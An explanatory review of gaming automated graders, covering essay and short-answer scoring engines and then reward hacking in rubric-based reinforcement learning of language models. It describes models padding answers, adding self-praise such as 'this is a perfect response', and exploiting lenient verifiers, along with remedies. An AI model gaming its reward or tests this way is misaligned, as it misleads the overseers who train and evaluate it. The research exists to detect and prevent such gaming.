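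The random letters in the paper's title earned full marks from the feature-based engine on a chemistry question. That engine counted short letter sequences to recognize misspelled words. It had learned that "ns", "nv" and "kg" tend to appear in good answers, since they occur in words such as "constant" and "investigation" and in the abbreviation for kilogram. On that question it accepted more than 90 percent of the random-letter answers. The neural network did equally badly on a physics question.

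Random letters test the engine's limits, since students would not normally submit them. The shuffled answers are closer to a realistic trick, because a student who remembers the right terms but not how they fit together could list them. They are also the hardest of the fakes to call worthless, since a teacher might give some credit for a jumbled answer that mentions bamboo and eucalyptus. Ding and colleagues nevertheless counted any score above zero as a failure.

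Ding and colleagues also tried to repair the engines. When they removed short letter sequences and single words from the first engine's features, it rejected all the fakes of most kinds, but it handled real students' misspellings, such as "bambboo" for "bamboo", less well. Adding shuffled answers to the training data worked best, with the smallest loss of accuracy on real answers, though some fakes still earned credit. A separate filter for nonwords wrongly removed about 3.6 percent of real answers, and another for improbable wording removed more than half.

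### Duplicated text in transformer engines

The next neural engines used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Developers take a transformer that has learned general patterns of language from a large amount of text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller set of scored answers. Willms and Padó (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, fine-tuned a transformer called RoBERTa to mark short science answers as correct or incorrect.

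The model made better use of word order and meaning than critics might have feared. When the researchers shuffled an answer or deleted its nouns, the model became more likely to mark it incorrect. Length misled it, however. A second copy of each answer reduced the model's accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points on different sets of questions, and a third copy by 9 to 14 points. Strings of random words gave a clearer result:

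| Random words | Marked correct, electricity questions | Marked correct, general science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Short string | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Average string | 10% | 17% |
| Long string | 57% | 67% |

Longer answers were more often correct in the training data, which included no long gibberish answers, so the model learned to associate length with correctness. Willms and Padó also describe an earlier experiment in which putting certain two-word phrases in front of an answer more than doubled the rate at which a similar model accepted wrong answers. The phrases worked only on answers that already somewhat resembled the right one.

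Duplication had a large effect on essay scores, too. In a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi, pasting in a second copy of the essay raised a transformer engine's scores by an average of .93 points on a scale from 1 to 6, according to Walsh and Ivan. ETS had begun filtering such duplication out of e-rater's essays years before. The scores probably rose for the reason Willms and Padó found, which is that an engine trained on essays in which longer work earned higher scores can learn to reward length, even if its developers didn't choose length as a feature.

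### Language models as graders

A large language model can grade an essay without training on scored examples. Given the question, the rubric and the essay, it returns a score, usually with reasons. Since the developer gives it no human scores to imitate, it cannot learn from such scores that long essays earn high marks.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, by Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), describes a trial of this approach on more than 1,500 practice exam essays by Estonian students in grades 9 and 12. The rubric had nine criteria, including argumentation, vocabulary and punctuation, each worth 0 to 3 points. The researchers submitted every essay nine times, asking for one rating each time so that the rating on one criterion would not affect the others. This is a sensible precaution against a halo effect, though the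 model still received the whole essay each time.

Between 46 and 68 percent of the models' total scores for ninth graders fell within the range set by two human graders, compared with 36 to 55 percent for twelfth graders. GPT-4.1 gave twelfth graders an average of 4.7 points more than the human graders did, on a 27-point scale. Telling it to be less lenient reduced the excess only to 4.3 points. An older kind of engine, which combined counts of corrections and other language features, did as well or better on several criteria, including punctuation.

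Leniency can also produce undeserved credit. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used the language model Qwen 2.5-72B to sort short science answers into five categories, and it often labeled irrelevant answers "partially correct". When the researchers replaced answers with a fixed phrase such as "I don't know", the model rejected over 90 percent of them. In some of the remaining cases, it supplied the missing content. Given only the word "solution", for example, it worked out a justification from the correct answer in its instructions and credited the student with it.

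Replacing words with synonyms made this model's grades less reliable than typing errors or paraphrasing did. A student who uses rarer words to impress a grader could therefore lose marks on a correct answer. However, a program chose the synonyms in this test, and some of them changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the lower grades on those answers may have been justified.

Text in an answer that is addressed to the grader can also shift a language model's score.

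### Padding a test of personal skills

Walsh and Ivan made the most systematic alterations to answers scored with a language model. In their test, students say what they would do in awkward situations, such as when two friends disagree about how to run a group project. The test measures skills such as collaboration and problem-solving from 1 to 5. GPT-5 models search the answer for evidence of these skills, and a regression formula derived from human ratings of 26,571 answers converts the results into a score.

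The researchers chose 545 answers spread across the 30 questions and the full range of scores. The last column below gives Cohen's d, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of scores.

| Alteration | Average words | Average score | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| Second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
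| Summary of the situation | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Answer paired with another question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Answer paired with a question on a different skill | 54 | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Length alone did not raise scores. Adding a summary of the situation made answers 77 percent longer and left their scores unchanged, while adding a second copy of the answer lowered scores by about .3 points. Walsh and Ivan thought the copy made answers less clear. A reader could plausibly object to that, but the test was not supposed to score structure or organization, and the copy removed none of the original evidence of skill. The penalty discourages gaming but may have little to do with the construct.

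The stock sentence was a promise to handle the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner". Adding it raised scores by an average of .17 points and narrowed their spread from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. The sentence is somewhat relevant, because respect matters in a dispute between friends, but a student can memorize it and use it for almost any question. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such sentence, so nobody knows whether adding three would raise scores by about half a point.

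Off-topic answers scored much lower, but most still scored above the minimum of 1. Only 35 percent of answers to a question about a different skill received a 1, as did 13 percent of answers to another question about the same skill. A student who memorized a good answer about collaboration could therefore expect partial credit on other questions about collaboration. The researchers recommended a separate flag for unusual answers, as ETS had long used with e-rater.

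Misspellings hardly affected scores until a program had altered about a third of the characters, which left the text barely legible. Walsh and Ivan also had a language model rewrite the answers at different reading levels. Average scores rose from 2.89 at a third-grade level to 3.22 at a first-year college level. They considered the differences across much of this range negligible, but the full gain of 0.33 is slightly larger than the loss from duplication. The simplest versions were also about 12 words shorter than the originals, so the rewriting may have removed some content.

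Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test, and they examined only their own system. They disclosed this and reported both the tricks that failed and the stock sentence that worked. Their results on spelling and vocabulary do not apply to a writing test, because spelling is part of what a writing test should measure.

### Length and style in essays graded by language models

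Researchers have compared how strongly human and machine scores correlate with essay length. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) reports a correlation of .73 for human scores, but a median of .42 for language models that had not seen scored examples. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a similar correlation for human scores, .71, on the essay collection ASAP 2.0, and a weaker one for the language model's scores. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, the model's scores had the stronger correlation, .33 compared with .18 for the human scores.

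One possible explanation is that language models respond to length about equally across tasks, whereas human raters respond to it strongly on some tasks and weakly on others. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* supports this. Across seven essay questions, the correlation between human scores and length ranged from .58 to .80, but the correlation for the models' scores changed little. The models agreed best with human raters on the questions where human scores depended least on length.

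*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* interprets the weaker correlation with length on ASAP 2.0 as a sign that the model followed the rubric's content criteria more strictly and avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality. The correlation alone cannot establish this because, as with the SAT essay, scores can rise with length even if graders don't reward it, when better writers write more. A grader who assigns scores partly at random will also show a weak correlation with length. The models in the other study did miss real differences between essays, giving an average of 4.00 to those that human raters scored 6 and 2.15 to those scored 1.

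Altered answers avoid this ambiguity because the writer stays the same. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) changed the style of answers in three subjects and had two language models grade them. Changes such as informal language barely affected programming grades and only slightly affected mathematics grades, but both models gave much lower grades to the altered essays. Some of this penalty may be deserved, since style is often one of the criteria for essays, but it is a bias to lower the rating for reasoning because the sentences sound casual.

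The result also differs from Walsh and Ivan's, where reading level had little effect. Their system used the language model to look for particular skills and calculated the final score with a formula, which gave style fewer ways to affect it. When a model assigns an essay an overall grade, the weight given to style depends on the model.

### One trick on four kinds of engine

Researchers have tried duplication on more kinds of engine than any other trick.

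| Engine | What it scored | Change made | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| JZ, in Higgins and colleagues' test | Short answers | Two extra copies | +.18 points |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, tested by Willms and Padó | Short science answers, correct or incorrect | One extra copy | Accuracy down 4 to 9 percentage points |
| Fine-tuned transformer, tested by Ravindran and Choi | Essays, 1 to 6 | One extra copy | +.93 points |
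| GPT-5 models with regression, tested by Walsh and Ivan | Answers about personal skills, 1 to 5 | One extra copy | −.29 points |

Ravindran and Choi found a gain of about 19 percent of the distance from the lowest score to the highest, while Walsh and Ivan found a loss of about 7 percent. Different scale lengths cannot explain why the effects went in opposite directions. Still, this difference alone does not show that fine-tuned networks made the problem worse and large language models then solved it.

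But the engines scored different things. An essay test usually rewards developed ideas, so an engine trained on its scores may learn to associate length with quality. In a test of personal skills, a 54-word answer may already contain everything the formula counts, so repeating it would add nothing. The language model in that test also did not set the score directly, and the system was designed to disregard writing quality, which an essay engine has to take into account.

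The average lift also depends on how many weak answers the researchers included, because an answer with the highest score cannot gain from any trick. Walsh and Ivan deliberately spread their answers across the scale. Only the language model system was tested by the people who built it, for their own company's exam, which gave them a chance to design it with these tricks in mind. Scoring Ravindran and Choi's duplicated essays with a language model, on the same scale, would show how much of the difference comes from the engine and how much from the task.

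## Language models trained against rubrics, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who tested scoring engines with altered answers had to think of each trick themselves, but a language model trained on rubric scores can learn tricks without anyone thinking of them first. In this method, called rubric-based reinforcement learning, the model writes many different answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well, whether that was a better answer or one that merely satisfied the grader.

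Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. It works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result or run the code, but no program can check medical advice this way. Developers can train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, but its scores tend to depend on superficial features such as length, and training it requires many human comparisons. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed giving each question its own rubric and using the rubric score as the reward.

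### From rubric to reward

One question in their medical collection is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction. The reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table lists shortened versions of the rubric's criteria and the weights Gunjal and colleagues used for each category. The last column shows the marks for an invented answer that does the arithmetic correctly and quotes the patient's measurements, but recommends all 780 mEq at once.

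| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows how to get 780, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
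| Says that the base deficit calls for cautious treatment | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Does not leave out the risks of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

A second language model, the verifier, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. If c is 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 for one it does not, and w is the criterion's weight, then

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

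Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards for questions with long and short rubrics are comparable. The invented answer earns 1.7 of a possible 5.3, or 0.32, although a doctor who followed it would take the risk described in the rubric's warning.

The model in training writes several answers to each question, 16 in this study, and the update compares them with one another. For each answer,

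advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four answers score .2, .4, .4 and .6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the words of the best answer and less likely to produce those of the worst. The cycle repeats with new questions for hundreds of steps.

Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so if an answer with a sound recommendation and two paragraphs of boilerplate earns an above-average reward, training reinforces the boilerplate too.

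Partial credit makes this kind of training more efficient. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, considered a pass-or-fail reward for a task on which the model succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the model is trained on groups of eight answers, all eight fail with a probability of .9⁸, or 43 percent. No answer in such a group scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from it. Rubric scores usually differ even among eight failed answers, so the model can still learn from them.

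### What the method gained

Gunjal and colleagues worked at Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data and evaluations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 20,000 medical questions and, separately, 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics using reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, served as verifier.

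For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model on a plain rating from 1 to 10. In relative terms, the best rubric method beat these by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, and by 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

In the best method, the verifier gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric, instead of using the weighted-sum formula above. This is closer to holistic scoring by a reader who has studied the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found the weighted sum easier to interpret but said it could be "brittle".

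GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain on HealthBench may reflect how that model grades. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because its multiple-choice questions have a correct option.

Unexpectedly, removing all the pitfall criteria from the rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 percent. The researchers suspected that these criteria, which language models had written, did not cover the mistakes the trained model would make.

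### A weak verifier and a strong one

Gunjal and other members of the team then took part in a study of how training on rubrics goes wrong, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the term reward hacking for cases in which a model's reward rises while the model moves away from what the reward was meant to promote. They wanted to separate errors by the verifier, which may credit criteria that an answer does not meet, from important omissions in the rubric, which can lead even a perfect verifier to reward the wrong answer.

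They trained the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large public collection written by language models. For each subject, they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, keeping all other settings the same.

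A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then measured the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three models rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
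|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

The panel judged that about two-thirds of the model's apparent gains by the end of the medical run with the weak verifier were not real. This estimate is cautious because all three judges had to agree.

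The rising percentage alone does not prove that behavior worsened, because if real progress slows while the verifier keeps making the same number of mistakes, those mistakes will make up a growing share of the new credits. But the panel's own scores for the model also stopped rising about halfway through training and then slipped, while GPT-4o-mini's continued to climb. Scores on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak verifier improved from .214 to .293 by step 200 and fell back to .277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter). The model trained with the strong verifier reached .319 and stayed close to it.

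With the weak verifier, the later part of training reversed some of the earlier gains, but both models still finished well above the untrained one on HealthBench.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, saw the same pattern in newer Qwen3 models. They had GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers to difficult HealthBench questions throughout training. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the score from Claude peaked at 31 percent and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 percent. If GPT-4o-mini were only more lenient, it would have given higher scores throughout, but that would not have made Claude's scores fall.

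Using larger models may not prevent the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. But Yang and colleagues found that the gap between the two graders shrank with model size, from 50 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 40 at 8 billion. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

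These findings depend on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' yes-or-no decisions with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 items in each subject. Out of 100 for agreement with the experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, was three to seven points behind the judges that overruled it, so some of the credits those judges rejected may have been defensible. The experts had also graded answers from older models, with different rubrics.

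### Three ways to give too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the verifier credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 read the verifier's and the panel's explanations and described each error in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted these descriptions by type. The examples below are invented and use the bicarbonate rubric.

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
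|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer shows how to get 780 mEq but never mentions the lower dose |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer recommends 150 mEq without giving a reason, and the verifier assumes the reason |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | The answer advises giving bicarbonate cautiously, and the verifier accepts this as the required dose |

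The first of these errors would add 0.7 points to the invented answer and raise its reward from .32 to .45. The verifiers made such errors despite instructions to reject any criterion that the answer did not fully meet.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. This suggests a general difficulty in checking free text against a list. The classification is biased, however, because GPT-5.4 was asked why the verifier "was fooled" and so could not answer that the verifier was right and the panel wrong.

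These figures cannot be used to show that the verifier's errors caused the decline in quality, because weak and strong verifiers differ in many ways. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested causation directly by introducing a known fault. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise, a blessing or certain words. They tried four features on two sets of tasks.

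In six of the eight settings, the model came to use the feature heavily, and its score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. Training on HealthBench with the bonus for self-praise lowered a model's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

The other two settings produced no reward hacking, probably because the model rarely wrote anything with the rewarded feature, and training can only reinforce what a model produces. On instruction-following tasks, the chosen words appeared slightly more often in good answers from the start, and the model was exploiting them by about step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took until about step 478 to exploit it. A model thus learns to exploit a proxy more easily when the proxy already correlates with quality, which is a problem because that correlation is the reason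 for choosing a proxy. Real verifiers presumably have weaker and less regular biases than a fixed bonus.

### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues next examined the medical model trained with the strong verifier. They gave the panel 500 questions, each with an answer from the trained model and one from the untrained model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent.

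The judges picked a winner both with and without the rubric on 432 questions. On 304 of them, or 70 percent, they chose the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. When judging without the rubric, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
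| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

In both subjects, the model trained with the strong verifier lost less than half as much overall quality as the one trained with GPT-4o-mini. But even in science, where it came closest to a tie, it won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without the rubric.

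The judges used a short rubric of another kind, not a general impression alone, because their instructions listed the five qualities in the table. They also had to count false claims and rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. The comparison shows that a model can do well on a list of required content and badly on a standard that rewards accuracy and brevity. A patient might well prefer that standard, but it was not neutral about length.

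Length also affects the rating for correctness. An answer with one or two minor errors got a 5, and one with five or more false claims got a 1, however many true claims it also contained. E-rater, by contrast, divided errors by length, which favored long essays. As the model met more of the criteria that asked for content, its answers to the same questions contained more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims barely changed. So the lower rating may reflect longer answers of about the same accuracy. The additional false claims are still a fault in medicine, because each one could do harm.

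The wording of the judge's instructions can greatly change the results. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge several models trained with modified rubric rewards. One of these models beat the untrained model in 20.7 percent of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, but in 88.6 percent under instructions from another study. Ryu and colleagues did not report how a model trained on the ordinary rubric reward fared under the second set of instructions.

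### What the criteria asked for

Mahmoud and colleagues thought the rubrics might explain why the judges' preference reversed. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions by what the verifier had to check. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. The imbalance is understandable, because an author can list the facts that belong in an answer but can hardly list every way to be misleading or long-winded.

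A hypothetical rubric with ten equally weighted criteria shows how this can reward a worse answer. Nine criteria require particular content, and the tenth requires the answer to have no errors.

| Answer | Content criteria met | Free of errors? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 of 9 | Yes | .4 |
| Padded | 5 of 9 | No | .5 |
| Padded, and the verifier overlooks the error | 5 of 9 | Credited anyway | .6 |

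Padding adds two more pieces of required content and a false claim, and it raises the reward from .4 to .5 without any verifier error. In a group of only these two answers, the average is .45 and the standard deviation is .05, so the padded answer has an advantage of +1 and the short one −1. Because each answer's difference from the average is divided by the standard deviation, a larger gap in reward would produce the same advantages, and even a slightly higher reward for padding can push the model firmly toward it.

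Giving the error criterion more weight would help only partly. With a weight of 2, the short answer and the padded one would tie. The weight would have to be at least 6 to keep an answer padded to meet all nine content criteria from winning. At that weight, a blank page, which contains no errors, would earn 6 of 15 points, or .4, the same reward the short answer originally received.

The real training differed from this example in one respect. The trained model met 42.5 percent of the presence criteria, up from 27.6 percent, but the share of absence criteria it met fell only from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. After weighting, the gain on presence criteria added about 13 points to a 100-point reward, and the loss on absence criteria subtracted about 0.2. Most of the decline the judges saw therefore did not lower the reward, because no criterion recorded it.

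Some of the gains were easy to achieve. The share of criteria the model met rose from 26 to 60 percent for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, and from 21 to 34 percent for specific factual statements, which carried about half the total weight. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The judges' preference reversed less sharply on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 percent of their weight to avoiding faults. Among questions where judging with the rubric and judging without it both produced a winner, the panel preferred the trained model on 68 percent with the rubric and the untrained model on 57 percent without it. That fits the explanation, but HealthBench differs from RubricHub in other ways, and Mahmoud and colleagues described their evidence on the cause as correlational.

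### Other tests of the reversal

Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting, so chance might have affected their results. Ryu and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions with a different verifier. In medicine, the trained model's answers were nearly four times as long as the untrained model's but won only 3.1 percent of comparisons with them. The share of presence criteria the model met rose by 15 percentage points, while the share of absence criteria it met fell by 3. In science, the trained model won 38.6 percent of comparisons.

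After the weights of the absence criteria were raised, the medical model still won only 8.5 percent. This is some evidence against the balance of weights being the main cause. But changing the weights cannot penalize a fault that none of the criteria mention.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats each training run three times, with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its medical tests use two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first is specific to each question and resembles the rubrics used in training. The second, which doctors had agreed on, covers whether the answer makes the right decision for the person, for example by stating clearly that they need emergency care. The smaller model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the first set but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the second.

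One trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care not get lost in a long text.

The same paper describes a version of the altered-answer method used on scoring engines. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation subtracted only 0.9 points, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. A developer could have seen before training that the rubric would reward mentioning items and barely penalize omitting important advice.

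*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to adding up the criteria, which lets easy points offset a missed decision. When the researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only for meeting whole groups, the model recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. Having the verifier rate the answer against the list as a whole recovered nearly 40 percent. Making answers 42 percent shorter recovered almost nothing, so length seems to have been more a symptom than the cause. More than half the loss remained in every case, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit important faults could account for some of it.

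The harm appeared in only some kinds of task. The researchers showed two language models pairs of answers without a rubric and recorded how often each preferred the untrained model's answer.

| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

These judges disagree so widely on science that a study using only one of them could have reported either a large success or a serious failure. The choice of judge also matters during training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five different verifiers and found that the results varied substantially.

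Training on a rubric does not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a short training run on instruction-following tasks in which the average rubric score rose from .756 to .795 while answers became a third shorter. The test covered only 81 prompts, which the researchers had also used to pick the best version of the model. Padding may have been a poor way to earn points on these tasks, since instructions often limit what an answer may contain.

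In writing, the task closest to the essays that rubrics were first made for, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves the reason open but suggests that models trained on writing may work new material into a piece instead of adding it at the end. Both judges may also prefer fuller, more elaborate prose. All the judges were language models, so having teachers read the same pairs could help settle which explanation is right.

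## Attempts to make rubric rewards harder to exploit, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers have tried to make rubric rewards harder for models to game by improving either the verifier or the rubric itself. Most judged their success with another language model and another rubric, so a remedy can look good for the same reasons that the original reward did.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

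Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, began with a theoretical question about which scoring errors do the most harm. Developers usually penalize a model in training for drifting far from the original model. Under such a penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. About 63 percent of the trained model's answers will then come from the top tenth of scores, and fewer than 1 percent from the bottom half. A rubric that misranks poor answers does little damage, while one that misranks the best answers can steer most of what the model writes.

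The remedy is to refine each rubric using strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first version, which a verifier uses to score a pool of answers from other models. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers, identifies what distinguishes them and adds or revises criteria accordingly. The cycle can repeat several times. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one of the answers met that criterion.

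The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the different rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model.

| Rubric used in training | Health: wins | Health: HealthBench score | Finance: wins | Finance: PRBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | .300 | 37.2% | .269 |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | .291 | 39.1% | .269 |
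| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | .316 | 42.2% | .284 |
| Refined on four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | .351 | 49.6% | .302 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues used the same model so that a mismatch between the rubric writer's preferences and the judge's would not confound the comparison, but this makes the win rates weak evidence of quality. The benchmark scores are more independent because professionals wrote the benchmarks' criteria, though they are still rubric scores.

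This method only partly solves the problem of incomplete rubrics. On pairs of strong answers, the first rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40 percent of the time and the most refined ones 48 percent, counting ties as errors. In longer training runs, the refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. The main cost comes before training, when a developer needs 80,000 answers from strong models (16 for each of 5,000 questions) and comparisons between them.

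### Criteria for tricks that appear during training

Models can invent new ways to exploit a rubric during training. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, such as recommending five to eight hikes in order of length under headings in a particular format. Early in the project, the model began adding remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which caused the verifier to give it undeserved credit.

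The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One required an answer without oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other required that the last sentence not be cut off. They also made the reward all or nothing, so an answer that failed any criterion earned zero. If the reward were instead the sum of nine equally weighted criteria, a model that praised its own answer would lose only a ninth of the reward, and it might make up the loss if the verifier wrongly passed it on another criterion.

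He and colleagues also trained a verifier, another copy of Llama 4 Maverick, to reproduce experts' judgments of whether answers met each criterion. Its agreement with the experts rose from .515 to .728 (1 is perfect), which is about the same as the agreement reached by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

The full method raised the share of answers that met every criterion on the researchers' own test from 51.4 to 58.1 percent. With partial credit, the share reached only 53.6 percent, although the model did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation. The test favored the all-or-nothing reward because it gave credit only for meeting every criterion. On IFEval, where a program can check the instructions without a rubric, the score rose from 89.9 to 90.0. The model had little room to improve there, so this result doesn't confirm or undermine the larger gain.

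No reported figure measures the effect of the two added criteria alone. According to He and colleagues, self-praise and overlong answers returned when the criteria were removed. This is good evidence that the criteria suppressed those tricks, but it does not show that the model found no others. ETS's advisories for repeated text had the same limitation. The criteria took almost no work to add, whereas the verifier needed expert judgments on answers to about 19,000 prompts.

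A developer can also automate the search for new criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Rezaei and colleagues (2025), compares answers from the model in training with reference answers and turns the differences into criteria as training proceeds. As Mahmoud and colleagues summarize the argument for this, a rubric written beforehand can miss behavior that emerges later. *Dr Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics, for a model that researches a question and writes a long answer. Both approaches address incomplete rubrics, but they add work throughout training, and a verifier that misapplies the old criteria may misapply the new ones too.

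### A signal for when to stop

A developer with a weak verifier could stop training before the model gets worse, but the rising training reward does not show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a signal for this, the self-internalization gap, that needs no outside judge.

At each checkpoint, the model receives 300 questions together with their rubrics and writes ten answers to each. The researchers then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

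gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

A token is a word or part of a word. If the two averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74 percent as likely without the rubric as with it. As the gap approaches zero, the model writes more as it would if it were given the rubric.

The model scored much higher when it could see the criteria. The reference panel of three leading models gave the untrained model .75 when its instructions included the medical rubrics. Training with the weak verifier never brought the model near that score when it had to answer without the rubrics.

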